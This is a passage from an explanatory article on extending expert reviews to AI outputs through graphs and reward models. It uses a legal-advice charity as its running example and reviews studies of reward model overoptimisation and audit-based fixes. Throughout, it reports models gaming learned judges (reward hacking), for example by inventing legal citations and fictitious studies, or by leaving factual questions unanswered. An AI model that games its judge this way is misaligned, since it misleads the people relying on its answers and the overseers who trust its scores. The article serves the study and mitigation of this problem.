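It also applies only to the batch as a whole. If 5% of the questions are about deposits, the sample contains about 20 answers to them, and the standard error for that topic would be about 4.5 points even if the propagated verdicts were as reliable there as in the rest of the batch.

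Rare failures are even harder to detect. If one answer in a thousand would cause a family to lose its home, 400 random reviews miss every such answer with probability 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 0.67. A 95% chance of finding at least one requires about 3,000 reviews.

### Judges without visible edges

A learned judge also extends expert verdicts to outputs that no expert has reviewed. A common type is the reward model, a neural network trained on human judgments to score any output. Developers use these scores to train the model that writes the outputs.

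The judge has no list of edges, but training it on one review also changes its scores for similar answers. A simple judge might add up points for an answer's features, such as citing a statute or stating a notice period. If the solicitor approves an answer that does both, training might raise the points for each feature by 0.1. The score of every other answer that cites a statute then rises by at least 0.1, even if it cites the wrong one. In effect, each review has an edge to every answer that shares features with the reviewed one, and the edge is stronger if they share more. Neural networks spread the effect of a review in a similar way, but through features that are much harder to identify.

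With an explicit graph, the charity can see which review led to a verdict, have the solicitor check a sample of edges, and delete the false ones. Answers with no close neighbour get no verdict, which shows that they need a review. A learned judge can combine evidence from many reviews, but it also scores answers unlike anything an expert has seen. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two on the same outputs. The random-sample correction works equally well for both, because it needs only the verdicts.

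### Training on propagated verdicts

So far, the outputs have stayed the same while the charity judged them. If developers train the producing model on propagated verdicts, it learns to produce more of the outputs that were rated highly, including those that were overrated. The error rate measured in the original sample then no longer holds.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three possible outputs, one of them rare and overrated. In a version for the charity, 49% of the model's answers are careful, 49% are vague and 2% contain an invented legal citation. The careful answers are right 90% of the time, the vague ones 60% and those with an invented citation 40%. If the propagated scores are 0.88, 0.60 and 0.95, they are nearly correct for the two common kinds of answer but much too high for the rare one.

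Training updates the shares with exponential weights, multiplying each share by exp(strength × score). The strength measures how far the developers let the model move from its starting point.

| Strength | Careful | Vague | Invented citation | Average propagated score | Share really right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 | 74% |
| 10 | 87% | 5% | 7% | 0.87 | 85% |
| 50 | 43% | 0% | 57% | 0.92 | 61% |
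| 100 | 2% | 0% | 98% | 0.95 | 41% |

Moderate training helps because it replaces vague answers with careful ones. Stronger training fills the output with invented citations while the propagated score keeps rising.

Correcting the average score before training would not have helped, because the damage comes from errors that favour some outputs over others. The average propagated score at that point is within 0.2 percentage points of the truth, so a random audit would reveal almost no average error to correct. Even a large average error can be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so the same output is selected.

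### How much of the improvement is real

Researchers call this overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied it by replacing human judgment with a "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's judgments, then optimised outputs to score well on the second model. The gap between the two models' scores grew predictably as they optimised harder.

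In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the apparent improvement is false. They trained small language models, with one to two billion parameters, against learned judges for 600 steps, and used the average of two larger reward models as the gold score. By the end, 41% to 66% of the gain in the judge's score was not matched in the gold score. The gold score levelled off instead of falling, which they attribute to a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. In the charity's example, the penalty would correspond to a limit on the strength.

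Their results also show how much invisible edges matter. Two of the judges, one from the Qwen family of models and one from Llama, learned from the same data and were equally accurate on new pairs of outputs, but training against them led to different problems that their accuracy would not have revealed. Models trained against the Qwen judge invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of test questions, up from 83% to 95% before that training. Models trained against the Llama judge did so in only 17% to 30%, but they left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered.

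More expert data made the judges harder to exploit. When Wang and colleagues selected the best of 64 outputs by the judge's score, 42% of the gain was false for judges trained on 5,000 pairs, compared with 17% for those trained on 80,000.

### Fresh reviews during training

Reviewing a new random sample after each stage of training shows what the model produces now. At strength 50 in the charity's example, the average propagated score is 31 points too high. With 100 reviews, the standard error is about 5 points, so the solicitor would easily detect the overestimate. About 57 of the 100 answers would contain an invented citation, compared with two before training, so the sample also provides the verdicts needed to correct the graph or retrain the judge.

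Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested regular retraining on two tasks, writing short stories and planning experiments in AI alignment. A stronger language model stood in for the human expert. Training against an uncorrected judge led to overoptimisation within a few hundred steps. Compared with training directly on the expert's scores, it achieved only 8% of the improvement on the stories and 39% on the plans.

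They then retrained the judge at regular intervals on the expert's written assessments of new outputs. With 3,000 assessments at the start and 1,500 more every 250 steps, this achieved the full improvement on the experiment plans with about a tenth as many expert assessments as direct training. On the stories, it achieved about 80% of the improvement with up to 20 times fewer assessments. Judges that learned only from the expert's numerical scores were much easier to exploit, and overoptimisation returned within 200 steps of every update. This suggests that the charity should keep the solicitor's notes as well as her verdicts.

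Ye and Benton tested a related method that put the expert's feedback into the judge's instructions. Trying to select the most informative outputs for review, such as those where the judge's scores varied most, did no better than selecting them at random.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) found in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that overoptimisation decreased as they repeatedly retrained the reward model on new feedback. But performance improves less with each repetition, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

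Expert verdicts can also go directly into the training signal. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues audited a random share of outputs during training and replaced the judge's score with the gold score. If the judge had overrated the output by more than a set tolerance, they also subtracted a penalty proportional to the excess. They raised the penalty rate as audits became rarer so that the average penalty for a given excess stayed the same, which resembles importance weighting.

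The table shows how often other language models preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's. The audit counts are calculated from the 307,200 outputs in each run, and the win rate for 5% is calculated from a reported difference.

| Share audited | Fine per unit of excess | Audits | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0 | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 6,100 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 15,400 | about 71% |
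| 20% | 5 | 61,400 | 71.4% |

Rare audits with large fines barely helped, even though the average fine was the same. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the noise that results when a few heavily fined outputs dominate each update. Updates in Exp3.G become noisy in the same way when the learner divides by a small probability.

They also tried auditing only outputs that one judge scored much higher than another. Per audit, this worked about as well as random selection, but the model produced slightly more outputs just below the threshold than expected, which could be due to chance. Since the model changes in response to the verdicts, like an adaptive adversary, it could still learn to avoid a predictable rule.

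These audits took little time because a reward model performed them. If each took a human expert seven minutes, as in Kim and colleagues' study of scientific criticisms, auditing 5% of the outputs would take about 1,800 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. Auditing 20% would take about four years and raise the win rate by less than one percentage point over auditing 5%.
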